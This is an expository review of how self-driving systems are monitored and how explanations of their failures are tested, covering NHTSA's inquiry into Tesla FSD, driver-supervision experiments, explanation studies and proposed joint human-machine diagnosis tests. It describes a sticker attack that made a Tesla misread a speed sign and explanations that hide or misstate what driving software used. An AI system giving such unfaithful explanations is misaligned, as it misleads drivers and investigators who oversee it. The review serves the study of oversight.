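In the United States, NHTSA is pursuing the case under its power to investigate defects in vehicles already on the road. Tesla must say whether it will file a safety recall for each relevant change to FSD, and give its technical or legal reasons if it won't. It must also estimate how much each change was expected to reduce crashes and report how much it did. If Tesla doesn't answer the letter fully, it can face civil penalties of up to about $139 million.

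Tesla needs approval from European authorities before it can offer FSD in Europe. At least twelve EU countries had approved it by early December 2026, according to Teslarati, while an EU-wide decision was still pending. UN Regulation No. 171 covers the approval of driver control assistance systems, which steer and control speed while the driver remains responsible.

Two voluntary standards are also relevant to monitors of this kind. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as glare blinding a camera that is working normally. UL 4600 covers the safety case for an autonomous product, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the product is acceptably safe.

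NHTSA doesn't cite any of these three documents in its letter to Tesla. It takes some definitions from SAE International's taxonomy but sets no maximum miss rate, maximum false alarm rate or minimum warning time. Tesla has to disclose how well its monitor performs, and NHTSA must then judge whether that is good enough.

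## Experiments with people: do explanations help anyone catch a failure?

When a car running FSD makes a mistake and its monitor gives no warning, only the driver can catch the mistake. Experiments can measure how often drivers do.

### The driver as the last monitor

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised highly reliable but imperfect automation. After 30 minutes, the vehicle in front left the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag, and the driver had to step in. Reminders to supervise kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. But neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits prevented every crash, and 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

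As monitors, these drivers had a recall of at most 72%. Because there were only 76 drivers, the 95% confidence interval for the crash rate is wide, from about 19% to 39%. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* attributes the crashes to mistaken expectations, meaning that the drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act. A camera that checks where the driver is looking would have rated all 21 drivers who crashed as attentive.

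An explanation might help such drivers, since they did not know that the car would not stop. But an explanation can't include an object that the software hasn't detected.

Drivers also get worse at watching for hazards the longer they supervise an automated car. *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018) compares this supervision to a classic vigilance task, which requires staying alert for long periods to catch rare, unpredictable events. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes a simulator study in which 60 licensed drivers watched the road with no controls to operate. They often failed to spot hazards that the automation had missed, and they missed more as the ride went on.

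How well a safety system works can change how closely people watch. In a simulator study of automatic emergency braking, 48 people drove through a suburb with a brake that missed some hazards, gave false alarms or worked perfectly. Drivers whose brake missed some hazards were more vigilant and did better when it failed in a potentially fatal situation. In a similar experiment published in 2019, drivers had nine encounters with the system before it failed to detect a pedestrian in the road. Those who had learned to expect misses were better at avoiding the pedestrian than those who had experienced false alarms or perfect braking.

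The 48-person study also found that drivers did worse when the car did more of the driving. (It calls its cars Level 3, but its drivers had to supervise, as at Level 2.) If the three groups were equal, each had only 16 people, so the size of these effects is uncertain. Still, the direction matters for anyone choosing a monitor by its recall. If $r_m$ is the monitor's recall and $r_d$ is the share of the remaining failures that the driver catches, then

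$$\text{failures nobody catches}=(1-r_m)(1-r_d)$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one car's monitor catches 80% of failures and its wary driver catches 80% of the rest, so 4% go uncaught. A second car's monitor catches 90%, but its driver relaxes and catches only half of the rest, so 5% go uncaught. A test of the monitors alone would favour the second car, even though more failures go uncaught in it.

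### What a rating of an explanation measures

Gilpin tested her monitors' explanations on 100 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each person read 40 explanations and rated them from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). Twenty explanations concerned a vehicle's planned action, and twenty concerned a description of a scene. In each set, the monitor had judged ten cases reasonable and ten unreasonable.

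People rated the explanations 3.94 on average. One explanation was that a laptop can't move on its own, so it is unreasonable for a laptop to move without context. People rated explanations of "reasonable" verdicts slightly higher than explanations of "unreasonable" ones, and explanations about scenes slightly higher than ones about driving plans, but neither difference was statistically significant.

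A score of 3.94 suggests that the explanations were readable and made sense. It doesn't show that anyone could use them to catch a failure, because the raters had none to catch. They didn't see a road, decide whether to intervene or predict what a car would do next. The study also had no comparison group that got a verdict with no explanation or with a deliberately bad one, so the score has no baseline.

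The most important omission is a comparison between explanations of right verdicts and explanations of wrong ones. Gilpin separately tested a monitor on 100 scene descriptions she had written, half of them reasonable. It accepted eight unreasonable descriptions and rejected ten reasonable ones. Most of these 18 mistakes came from ConceptNet, the public database of everyday facts that the monitor consulted. For example, ConceptNet linked "hamburger" to "food" and "food" to "animal", so the monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street, with the explanation that a hamburger is an animal that can move on its own.

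This explanation is obviously wrong, but a subtler false fact could produce a plausible one. If people also rated explanations of wrong verdicts at 3.94, the explanations would make the monitor's mistakes more persuasive without helping anyone notice them. Gilpin could have measured this by including explanations of the 18 wrong verdicts and comparing their ratings with the others.

Gilpin cites a warning that relying on human ratings can lead researchers to build persuasive systems instead of transparent ones, and she considers it unethical to simplify a description to increase trust. She also proposes a more demanding standard, completeness, by which an explanation is better if it lets people anticipate the system's behaviour in more situations, but her user study didn't measure it.

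### Wrong explanations of good driving

Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, tested what happens when the explanation is wrong and the driving is fine. They made 10- to 30-second videos of a simulated self-driving car in situations such as passing a cyclist, avoiding a driver who had run a red light and slowing for a pedestrian. A message on the dashboard explained what the car was doing and why, and a synthetic voice read it aloud.

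Every scenario had three versions with identical driving but different explanations. In one scenario, the car slowed for a pedestrian, and the accurate explanation was "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second version gave the right action but the wrong reason, replacing the pedestrian with a cyclist. The third gave the wrong action as well, saying that the car was merging right because of a cyclist. The 232 participants, mostly young and 74% of them women, each saw all three versions of nine scenarios in random order. Kaufman and colleagues later dropped three of the 27 scenarios because the car drove imperfectly in them.

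| Average rating, from 0 to 10 | Accurate explanation | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the car's driving ability | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Comfort relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |

After allowing for differences between people and scenarios, a wrong reason lowered confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and an explanation with both parts wrong lowered it by 2.29. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 2.5 points for individual ratings, so the drops are roughly 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a change of a few words.

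Participants also chose whether they would rather rely on the car or take control. They chose to rely on it 36.5% of the time when the explanations were accurate, 24% when the reason was wrong, and 16% when both parts were wrong. The car drove well every time, so taking over would have been unnecessary. Wrong explanations could therefore cause needless disengagements, which make takeover records hard to interpret.

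Confidence in the driving fell by a further 0.45 points when the wrong action described in the message would have caused a crash if the car had taken it. Kaufman and colleagues write that people were also far less comfortable relying on the car in these cases, but the difference, 0.38 points, was not statistically significant.

The participants were not necessarily irrational. If a car announces a cyclist where there is a pedestrian, its perception may be wrong, and a passenger has reason to trust its driving less. The message is evidence about the driving if it reports what the planner is using, but if a separate program writes it, the mistake may have nothing to do with how the car drives.

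The study shows that people can notice a wrong explanation when they are watching the road and the error is plain. This is encouraging because Kaufman and colleagues cite other work in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system. But the participants saw the same drive three times with different messages, which drew attention to the differences, and they rated videos at no risk to themselves. The study also had no version without an explanation. Because the car never drove badly, the experiment could measure the doubt that a wrong explanation creates but not whether an accurate one helps people catch a dangerous mistake.

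### Explanations and mental models

A driver who understands why a car behaves as it does should be better at anticipating its mistakes. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) tried to improve that understanding with a real Motional car in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*. A mental model here is the driver's idea of what the car is responding to.

The car's planner generates 146 possible paths, scores each one by how closely it resembles human driving, and follows the path with the highest score. The researchers' method, CW-Net, adds a step before the scoring. A classifier $C$ first rates each path on concepts that people understand, such as "Close to cyclist" or "Approaching stopped vehicle". A second component, $R'$, then computes the score from those ratings. If $z_i$ is the network's internal description of the scene and path $i$, the score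 is

$$r'_i=R'\big(C(z_i)\big)$$

The score depends only on the concept ratings, so these ratings help determine which path the car chooses. An explanation generated after the choice might not reflect what caused it.

An experienced safety driver tested the car on a closed course and a private lot, with the concept ratings on a screen. In three situations, the ratings contradicted what the driver believed.

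| What the car did | Driver's first belief | Concept rating | What the team found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped near parked vehicles | A passenger drop-off zone was the cause | "Close to another vehicle" was high | The car set off again once the driver had moved it away from the vehicles |
| Stopped beside a traffic cone | The cone was the cause | "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked, though no vehicle was there | The car stopped in the same place after the team removed the cone |
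| Stopped for a cyclist | The car could handle cyclists | "Close to cyclist" stayed below 1% | Backup rules had stopped the car, and the planner's own path would have hit the cyclist |

The cyclist case is the best evidence in these studies that an explanation can help a person catch a failure. From the outside, the car appeared to be behaving perfectly, but the low rating revealed a dangerous gap in the planner. The driver responded by switching on the automation at lower speeds. However, the case involved one professional driver on a closed course, with a researcher and a support engineer in the car, and no comparison driver without the screen.

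Kenny and colleagues then recruited 120 people online, one of whom failed the attention checks. The participants watched videos of the three events. One group read CW-Net's explanations, and the other read only that the car had learned from expert human drivers. Everyone rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's mistaken first belief, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 3.37 with CW-Net's explanations and 5.46 without them, a difference of 1.58 standard deviations.

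This is a very large effect, but it doesn't show that participants became better at predicting the car's behaviour. They rated one explanation of something that had already happened, and nobody asked them what the car would do next or where else it might fail. Kenny and colleagues avoided asking about the correct belief because the explanation practically stated it, and people might have just agreed. The same objection applies to the question they did ask. Someone who has just read that the car stopped because it detected a stopped vehicle has an obvious reason to stop blaming the cone.

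A fourth event, which the researchers left out of the main results, illustrates this worry. The car had braked for no visible reason, and the explanation again pointed to a stopped vehicle. Further analysis showed that the stopped-vehicle concept had not caused the braking and that the component that generates paths was at fault. Participants who read the explanation still moved away from the driver's first belief by a statistically significant amount, so the test gave a positive result for an explanation that named the wrong cause.

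A simple change would have measured prediction. After reading the explanations, participants could have watched the start of a new video and said whether the car would stop. The safety driver did something close to this at the parked vehicles, where the rating suggested that the car would move if it had more room, and it did. (In that event, the concept classifier was running alongside the original planner and did not influence it, so the rating was not part of the cause.)

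The concept ratings would also make poor alarms by themselves. On data held out from training, "Approaching stopped vehicle" had a recall of 89% but a precision of 20%, and "Pedestrian" had a recall of 84% but a precision of 3%. The published average "accuracy" of 54% doesn't show that the ratings are reliable, because the accuracy given for each of these two concepts is the average of its precision and recall. A driver who looked up every time the screen showed a pedestrian alert would usually find nobody there, and might start ignoring the alerts.

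### When the action or the explanation is wrong

A car's action can be right or wrong, and so can the explanation for it. *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel, 2024) describes the four combinations and illustrates them partly with answers from Video-LLaVA, a model that answers questions about videos.

| | Right explanation | Wrong explanation |
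|---|---|---|
| Right action | The car drives correctly, and the explanation matches the scene | The car turns right, and the model explains why it is turning left |
| Wrong action | The car runs a red light, and the system reports that it should have stopped | The car runs a red light, and the model answers that the light had turned green |

Kaufman and colleagues tested the case where the car acts correctly but gives a wrong explanation, and the main harm there is lost trust. An accurate explanation of a wrong action can be useful, because the driver learns that something is wrong and engineers get a record of it.

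Atakishiyev and colleagues regard a wrong action with a wrong explanation as the worst case. The car is doing something dangerous, and the explanation gives the driver a reason to let it continue. A driver who looks up after the car has run a red light and hears that the light was green may believe it, since the light is now behind them. The log could mislead an investigator who relies on it in the same way. Without an explanation, the driver would at least have wondered why the car hadn't stopped.

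The table needs refining, because "wrong" can mean false about the road or about the system. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a black sticker on a 35 mph speed limit sign. A Tesla Model S read the sign as 85 mph and accelerated. Atakishiyev and colleagues suggest that a message such as "The speed limit is 85 mph, accelerating" could have prompted a passenger to intervene. That message is false about the road, and the action is wrong, so it belongs in the table's worst cell. But it is still helpful, because it accurately reports how the system misread the sign.

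The woman at the roadworks also shows that the most dangerous explanation is one that hides the driving software's mistake, even if it describes the scene correctly. If the car is about to pass too close to her and the screen reads "Passing a traffic cone", an attentive driver can see that the car has mislabelled her. If a separate program instead looks at the camera image and writes "Passing a pedestrian", the description is more accurate, but the planner is still treating her as a cone and the driver has lost the only clue to the mistake.

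### Checking whether an explanation is true to the system

People can judge whether an explanation is convincing by reading it, and whether it describes the road accurately by looking at the road. But to find out whether it reflects what the driving software used, a tester has to change something and see what happens.

Removing the traffic cone was a test of this kind. If the cone had caused the car to stop, taking it away should have changed the car's behaviour, and it didn't. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe a similar method for recorded images, in which a program erases a pedestrian and checks whether the predicted action changes from "Stop" to "Go". The same edit can test the reason a car gives for its action. If the stated reason for stopping is a pedestrian, but the car still stops in the same place after the pedestrian is erased, that reason was at best incomplete.

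A fluent model can easily fail even to describe the scene correctly. Atakishiyev and colleagues tested Video-LLaVA on six driving clips of 4 to 12 seconds. It correctly answered ordinary questions about three clips, but gave wrong answers about the other three, for which the researchers had written misleading or difficult questions. When asked about a traffic light in a scene that had none, it reported a red one, following the wording of the question instead of the video.

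Six hand-picked clips can't provide an error rate. They also can't show whether the explanations reflected how the driving software made its decisions. Video-LLaVA only processed recordings, so even its correct answers were guesses about another driver's reasons. A car that used such a model for its display could give accurate descriptions without revealing anything about its planner.

Some driving models write out their reasoning. The consistency check in *Drive the Thoughts* can expose a model that writes "stop" and then accelerates, but a match between reasoning and trajectory is weaker evidence that the model is working properly. A model that mistakes a red light for a green one may write "the light is green" and drive on, so its reasoning and trajectory match but are both wrong. The written reasoning may also have had no influence on the trajectory. A tester could check this by changing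 the reasoning but not the images and seeing whether the trajectory changes.

Gilpin's explanations are true to the system in a narrower sense. They accurately reflect the monitor's reasoning, as the hamburger example shows, but don't explain why the vision network chose a label. If the monitor rejects "traffic cone" because the object is too tall, the driver learns why the label is implausible but not what led the network to it. This may be enough to catch the failure, but it isn't enough to repair the network.

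### From a better explanation to a better response

A designer who relies only on drivers' ratings can also choose a less safe explanation, because drivers don't always prefer the one that helps them drive most safely. Kaufman and colleagues cite a simulator study by Koo and colleagues in which drivers preferred to hear only why the car was acting, but drove more safely when they heard both what it was doing and why.

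To test directly whether explanations improve detection, an experimenter would give three groups of drivers a car that sometimes fails. One group would get no alarm, one a plain alarm, and one an alarm with an explanation. The plain alarm is needed because a driver who looks up after hearing "Pedestrian ahead" might have looked up just as quickly after a beep. The experimenter would measure how many failures each group caught, how often drivers took over needlessly, and how quickly they responded. Gilpin, Kaufman and colleagues, and Kenny and colleagues in their online study all measured opinions instead.

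Explanations also take time. At an ordinary speaking pace of 150 words a minute, the seven words of "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road" last 2.8 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 39 metres. In the earlier example of the woman stepping into the lane, the lead time was a little over three seconds, so a driver who waited for the end of the sentence would have almost no time left. Atakishiyev and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers reacted faster with four seconds' notice than with seven, but took over less well. A short alarm before the explanation would let the driver start braking first, but the explanation would then come too late to help the driver decide whether to brake.

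## Proposed tests in which a human and a machine must explain a failure together

Near the end of her thesis, Gilpin proposed a more demanding test of explanations than rating them. She argued that researchers should evaluate explanations of errors "on tasks instead of data", using tasks that nobody can complete without explanations. In a joint explanation task, a person and a machine would work together and would have to explain things to each other.

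A false explanation can get a high rating if it is convincing, but in a joint task it should lead the pair to a wrong answer. The proposal also fits Gilpin's view that a good explanation is interactive, so the listener can ask for details and follow up on the reply. She gave several examples of suitable tasks but left designing them to future work.

### Debugging by dialogue, and Hanabi

In Gilpin's main example, computer debugging, a program and a person exchange explanations until they correctly identify the root cause of an error. After the near miss at the roadworks, for example, the person might ask why the car passed so close to the woman. The machine might reply that it had planned a path around a stationary cone, and the person might then ask which sensor had reported a cone. Gilpin doesn't specify what each partner would know at the start or how to score the result.

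Her other example is Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players try to build a stack in each of five colours, in rank order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one or gives a hint. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in the partner's hand. If a player plays a card that doesn't fit, the team loses a life, and the third such mistake ends the game.

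Gilpin chose Hanabi because players must collaborate to succeed, and she expected self-explanation to matter in such games. The game is also easy to score. But a hint states a fact, such as "these two cards are red", without giving a reason, and the players have no failure to diagnose. A program that plays Hanabi well can cooperate with limited information, but this is only weak evidence that it could explain why a car mistook a pedestrian for a cone.

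### Hazards that a driver has to imagine

Gilpin also wants driving tests that require anticipation. In one scenario, a large truck near a crosswalk hides a pedestrian. Human drivers can imagine that someone might be there, and she asks how a car could do the same if it had never encountered the situation. Another scenario is starting on a steep hill, which she learned to do in San Francisco by using the brake and accelerator at the same time. She also suggests asking a car what a neighbouring driver is trying to do, or having it review its own actions after it notices a new road sign.

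The truck scenario would be fairly easy to score. Suppose a pedestrian could step out 10 metres ahead, and the car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The highest speed $v$ from which it can stop in time satisfies

$$0.5v+\frac{v^2}{2\times 7}=10 \quad\Rightarrow\quad v\approx 8.8\text{ m/s}$$

The right speed is about 32 km/h whether or not a pedestrian is present, so a tester could run scenes of both kinds and check whether the car slows to that speed before it reaches the gap. However, a car could pass this test without explaining anything. To make it a joint explanation task, the tester would have to give some of the information to a person, such as a passenger who saw a child run behind the truck.

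The later work on anticipation moved away from joint tasks. *Anticipatory Thinking Challenges in Open Worlds* (Amos-Binks, Dannenhauer and Gilpin, 2023) proposed generating images of rare objects, such as faded stop signs, and of rare scenes, such as a truck carrying traffic lights. A detector may label every object in the truck scene correctly, but the car must still work out that those lights don't control the traffic. The paper also proposed tests in *Dungeon Crawl Stone Soup*, a video game with over 600 kinds of monster, in which a player must prepare for dangers before entering a new region. It reports no results, and none of its tests needs a human partner. *Perception Challenge*, a set of slides by the same three researchers, lists human-readable explanations as a goal of the same programme.

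Amos-Binks and Gilpin's *Anticipatory Thinking Assessment* describes a small prototype for faded stop signs. The program changed the colours of ten road-sign images step by step and checked when ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, gave a different label. ResNet-50 has no category for stop signs, so "street sign" usually counted as correct. For seven of the ten images, altering any one of the red, green or blue channels produced a wrong label within 30 steps. Altering only the red channel produced a wrong label for all ten images within six steps.

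The program searched for changes that would alter the label, so these results don't show how ordinary fading affects a classifier. The prototype also compares the classifier with two imaginary drivers, a defensive one who stops at 95% of stop signs and an aggressive one who stops at 50%. Amos-Binks and Gilpin made up both numbers for illustration and left tests with human drivers to future work.

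So far, Gilpin and her colleagues have built tools that produce difficult images, including DANGER, a program that rearranges traffic. The hidden pedestrian, the hill start and the debugging dialogue still appear to be proposals.

### SRI's image-guessing game

Before Gilpin finished her thesis, Ray, Yao and colleagues at the research institute SRI International tested whether explanations help a person and a machine complete a task together. Their paper, *Can You Explain That?* (2019), used a game like Twenty Questions. The machine picks a secret image from a set of similar ones, and the player tries to identify it by typing questions such as "How many people?" The machine's answers are often wrong, so the player has to decide which ones to trust.

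The machine could explain its answer by highlighting the parts of an image that most influenced it, listing the objects it had recognised, or answering five related questions. In one game, it reported a toilet, so the obvious choice was a bathroom image with a prominent toilet. The explanations suggested that it might have mistaken a bathtub or sink in another image for a toilet. The player then asked whether there was a sink and found the right image.

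In the first experiment, about 60 people in six teams played 206 games with 20 images each. Players could use explanations but lost points for doing so. They won 47% of the games in which they used explanations and 28% of the others. This comparison is weak because players chose when to use explanations and used them more often as they gained experience. The published percentages imply that 40 of the 49 games without explanations came from the first half of play, compared with 63 of the 157 games with them. Practice may therefore account for some of the difference in win rates.

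The second experiment was better controlled. Sixty-nine people played 1,469 games with five images each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one type of explanation or to none. Players in the explanation groups alternated between five games without explanations and five with them.

| Explanation | Games won without it | Games won with it |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted parts of the image | 64.9% | 66.7% |
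| Answers to related questions | 64.5% | 71.5% |
| Both | 63.3% | 69.0% |
| All three groups together | 64.3% | 69.3% |

Ray and colleagues report an overall improvement of eight percentage points, measured against everyone's first five games, including those of the group that never saw explanations. Players who saw explanations improved by five points compared with their own games without them. Highlighting alone had no statistically significant effect.

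Players won less often in games where independent raters judged the explanations to be wrong than in games without explanations. Correct explanations alone weren't enough to raise the win rate, but they helped when most of the machine's answers in a game were wrong. Ray and colleagues did not assign right and wrong explanations at random, so a difficult image may sometimes have caused both a bad explanation and a lost game.

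Unlike a rating, the game measures what people can do with an explanation, and it includes a proper comparison with games played without one. But players won almost two-thirds of their games without explanations, whereas guessing would have won one in five. Explanations helped but weren't necessary, and Gilpin's proposal requires them to be. The exchange was also uneven, because the person asked questions but never had to explain anything to the machine.

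### Finding the cause of a failure

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested Gilpin's debugging dialogue with a person and a driving system, but several have tested parts of it.

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, asked 70 people to find out why a simulated robot had failed to make coffee. The researchers trained the robot in a game world that never changed, then removed, moved or blocked an object. Participants watched the failure, then identified its cause by choosing one of four objects and one of four things that might have happened to it, so a random guess had a one-in-16 chance of being correct.

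Everyone saw four snapshots of the robot's attempt. For 37 participants, each snapshot came with a generated picture of what the robot would have needed to find in order to act correctly. A model that works backwards in time produced these pictures. If $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the robot's action, the model estimates

$$\Pr(s_t\mid s_{t+1},a_t)$$

Participants with the generated pictures found the right cause 64.9% of the time, and those without them 26.5%. Participants with the pictures did better in all four scenarios, although only 27% of them solved the hardest one. The average time per scenario was almost the same, at 3.55 minutes with the pictures and 3.68 without.

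This is good evidence that a machine's expectations can help people diagnose its failures. But the robot had learned in the world before it was changed, so its expectations closely matched the original, and participants could find the cause by comparing two pictures. A car on an unfamiliar road has no such original for comparison. Participants also couldn't question the robot, and Singh and colleagues didn't test deliberately wrong pictures.

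Recent work on driving has concentrated on diagnosis by machines. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes a program that traces a failure to a module of the driving software. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) applies several language-model agents to failures of Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The agents use a short report written by a person and a recording of the drive to produce a ranked list of possible causes.

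In tests on 12 past incidents, the agents ranked the faulty software file among their top three causes in ten. A single agent using the same model found it in eight, at about a ninth of the cost. In one case, the single agent followed a wrong theory from the person's report. But in another, only the agent that received the person's theory gave a fully correct explanation. The person and the machines did not discuss the failure, so nobody could correct a misunderstanding.

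Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, studied when a machine should start such a discussion. In their simulation, a robot arm fails because of a known cause, such as a weak grip or a heavy object. It can attempt a repair immediately or ask a person first. A correct repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one costs 11 in total, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If $p$ is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

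$$\text{act}=11-10p \qquad\qquad \text{ask}=6-1.5p$$

The robot should therefore ask a question when $p$ is below about 0.59. The six models that Pathak and Krishna tested did not follow this rule, and raising the penalty for asking didn't reliably make them ask less. In some cases, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning almost eliminated refusals to diagnose. The "person" was a script that replied the same way whatever the question, so the study can't show whether the models asked good questions.

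Other robot studies have involved people more directly. In the user study in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a real robot arm told people which part of a task it had not learned, so that they could demonstrate it. Its explanations were always correct by design. In *HEXAR* (2026), annotators checked a robot's explanations and found that they named the root cause 97% of the time, but the annotators did not use the explanations to solve a problem. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people and an AI system solve a puzzle together and repair misunderstandings, but the partners did not have to diagnose a failure.

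### An illustrative test for a driving failure

This design is an illustration, and nobody has run it. A tester creates failures in a simulator by putting one fault into one part of a driving system, then repeats each drive without the fault. If the car now behaves correctly, the fault was a cause of the failure.

In one case, the car passes too close to the woman at the roadworks. The tester has installed a camera network trained on images with no partly hidden pedestrians. The person watches the video, in which a barrier hides the woman from the waist down. The machine has the log, which records that the camera module changed her label from "pedestrian" to "cone" two seconds before the car passed her. The planner then left the smaller gap it allows for cones.

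The pair can't tell from the video which part of the system went wrong, or from the log what was unusual about the scene. They must choose one of four components and one of four conditions. The correct choices are "camera module" and "partly hidden person". The machine's explanation should report facts from the log without stating the answer. Otherwise the test would mainly measure reading, which was a weakness of Kenny and colleagues' online study.

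The test has four arms, and the score is the share of cases in which the participants find the correct root cause. The table gives three invented sets of results.

| Arm | Result A | Result B | Result C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Machine alone | 40% | 40% | 75% |
| Both, with the true explanation | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Both, with an explanation from another case | 58% | 74% | 30% |

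In result A, the content of the explanation helps. In result B, an explanation of a different failure helps almost as much, so the benefit must come from something else, such as spending longer on the problem. In result C, the pair does no better than the machine alone and a wrong explanation does serious harm, so people seem to accept whatever explanation the machine gives.

The borrowed explanation has to be plausible, because participants would reject one that mentioned a cyclist where there was none. It should come from a similar scene with a different cause, such as another roadworks case in which the planner caused the failure. If the person asks follow-up questions, the machine must also answer them from the other case's log, or its replies will expose the substitution.

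A fifth arm could give the person the log but no explanation. This would help show whether any advantage over the human working alone comes from the machine's explanation or only from the extra information in the log.

The tester should also record how long each correct answer takes. Average times can mislead if they include quick wrong answers, so it is better to report the share of cases solved correctly within two, five and ten minutes.

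Suppose the tester wants to detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the share of correct answers. With a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, the number of cases needed in each arm is approximately

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[0.60\times0.40+0.75\times0.25]}{(0.75-0.60)^2}\approx 149$$

At 149 attempts per arm, four arms would need about 600 in total. Making three comparisons between arms, with a standard correction for multiple comparisons, would raise the requirement to about 200 per arm. If each person solves ten cases, their answers will be correlated because some people are better at diagnosis than others. A modest correlation of 0.1 would raise the requirement from 149 to about 283 attempts per arm.

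The number of cases needed depends even more on the size of the effect. Detecting an effect as large as the one Singh and colleagues found would take only about 23 independent cases per arm. Detecting the five-point improvement in SRI's game would take about 1,400, almost the total number of games in SRI's controlled experiment.

### Private codes and unequal partners

A human and a machine can pass such a test without a real explanation if they have learned a private code. For example, if the machine always used "slow" for camera faults and its regular partner had learned this, the pair would score well, but a new driver would not know what "slow" meant.

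This is a known problem in Hanabi. Programs that learn by playing with copies of themselves can achieve high scores but often do badly with other partners. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, tested whether partners' choices convey anything beyond the literal content of their hints. For each card played, they calculated the probability $\hat p_i$ that it would fail, given only the hints and the visible cards. If $y_i$ is 1 when the card fails and 0 when it fits, the gap over $N$ plays is

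$$\text{convention gap}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\hat p_i-y_i\right)$$

In one example, a player knows that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. Eight unseen cards fit that description, and three of them can go on the stacks, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8. If players regularly succeed with such cards more than three times in eight, their partners' choices must carry extra information.

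The gap was 26 percentage points for pairs of people and slightly below zero for pairs of simple rule-based programs. People playing with programs took similar literal risks whichever program they had, but 34% of their cards failed with a program that did not consider intent when choosing hints, compared with 14% with one that did. Ordinary human communication probably depends on unstated assumptions too, so a test that removed them all would be unrealistic. But Fukushima and colleagues caution that the gap doesn't measure how much extra information the partners' choices conveyed, or show that the players used it. It also doesn't prove that partners share a convention, since it is positive even when a partner just tends to hint at playable cards.

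Capable machines can also misunderstand each other because of unstated assumptions. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a small Hanabi game with one life in which Gemini 3 Pro gave GPT 5.2 a hint meant to make it play a newly indicated card. GPT 5.2 assumed that every card the hint touched was useful and chose an older one, which was a duplicate that could no longer be played.

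The best defence against private codes is to pair the machine with people who have never worked with it. A tester could also give a transcript to someone who took no part in the exchange and ask them for the root cause. If the outsider can find it too, the partners probably weren't using a code. Swapping in an explanation from another case wouldn't reveal a code, because an explanation of the wrong case would be just as misleading whether it was coded or plain. Simulated partners are only a partial substitute for new people. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) tests Hanabi programs with artificial partners trained on human games, but acknowledges that these partners still need validation through direct play with people.

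A pair may also succeed because the person is capable, even if the machine is poor. Pathak and Krishna's results come close to this. Without help, the models diagnosed failures from camera images no better than a rule that always named the most common cause. When they asked the scripted person, who was right 80% of the time, four of the models reached 70% to 81% accuracy, and nearly all of that success came from the person's answer.

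Comparing the pair with each partner alone helps but isn't enough, because the pair may just be good at choosing between the partners' answers. In result A above, the human is right in 60% of cases and the machine in 40%. If their mistakes are independent, at least one of them is right in 76% of cases, so a pair could score 75% this way.

A stronger reply is to divide the information so that neither partner can succeed alone. *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025) does this with a logic puzzle by giving each player only some of the rules. A natural division for robot failures would give the machine the force data and the person the video. Pathak and Krishna could identify the cause of a failed grasp 99% of the time from force measurements but only about 55% of the time from camera images.

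Dividing the information makes communication necessary, but it can also make the task harder than it would be in practice. *GPTNT* (2026) tests language models on a bomb-disposal game in which one player works on the bomb and the other has the manual. Most models did better when a single model had access to both the bomb and the manual. A test on driving failures should also include a run in which the machine has all the data, because a pair may fail through poor communication even when the machine could have found the cause with all the data.

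### Diagnosis after the fact

Finding a cause without time pressure doesn't show that an alarm would sound in time. Singh and colleagues' participants took about three and a half minutes per failure, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel about three kilometres. A machine could also do well in the illustrative test without a working alarm, because the tester has already told the participants that something went wrong.

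Claims based on a joint diagnosis should be limited to whether an explanation helps engineers or investigators find the right thing to repair. Measuring the monitor's misses, false alarms and lead time still requires a separate test.

A tester could bring the two closer together by playing drives in real time, including some without a fault. The person would have to decide whether to intervene while braking could still work, and could diagnose the cause afterwards. The test would measure whether a short explanation improves the immediate response and whether a longer one improves the diagnosis. A dialogue would usually be too slow to help with the decision to intervene.

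### Who knows the right answer?

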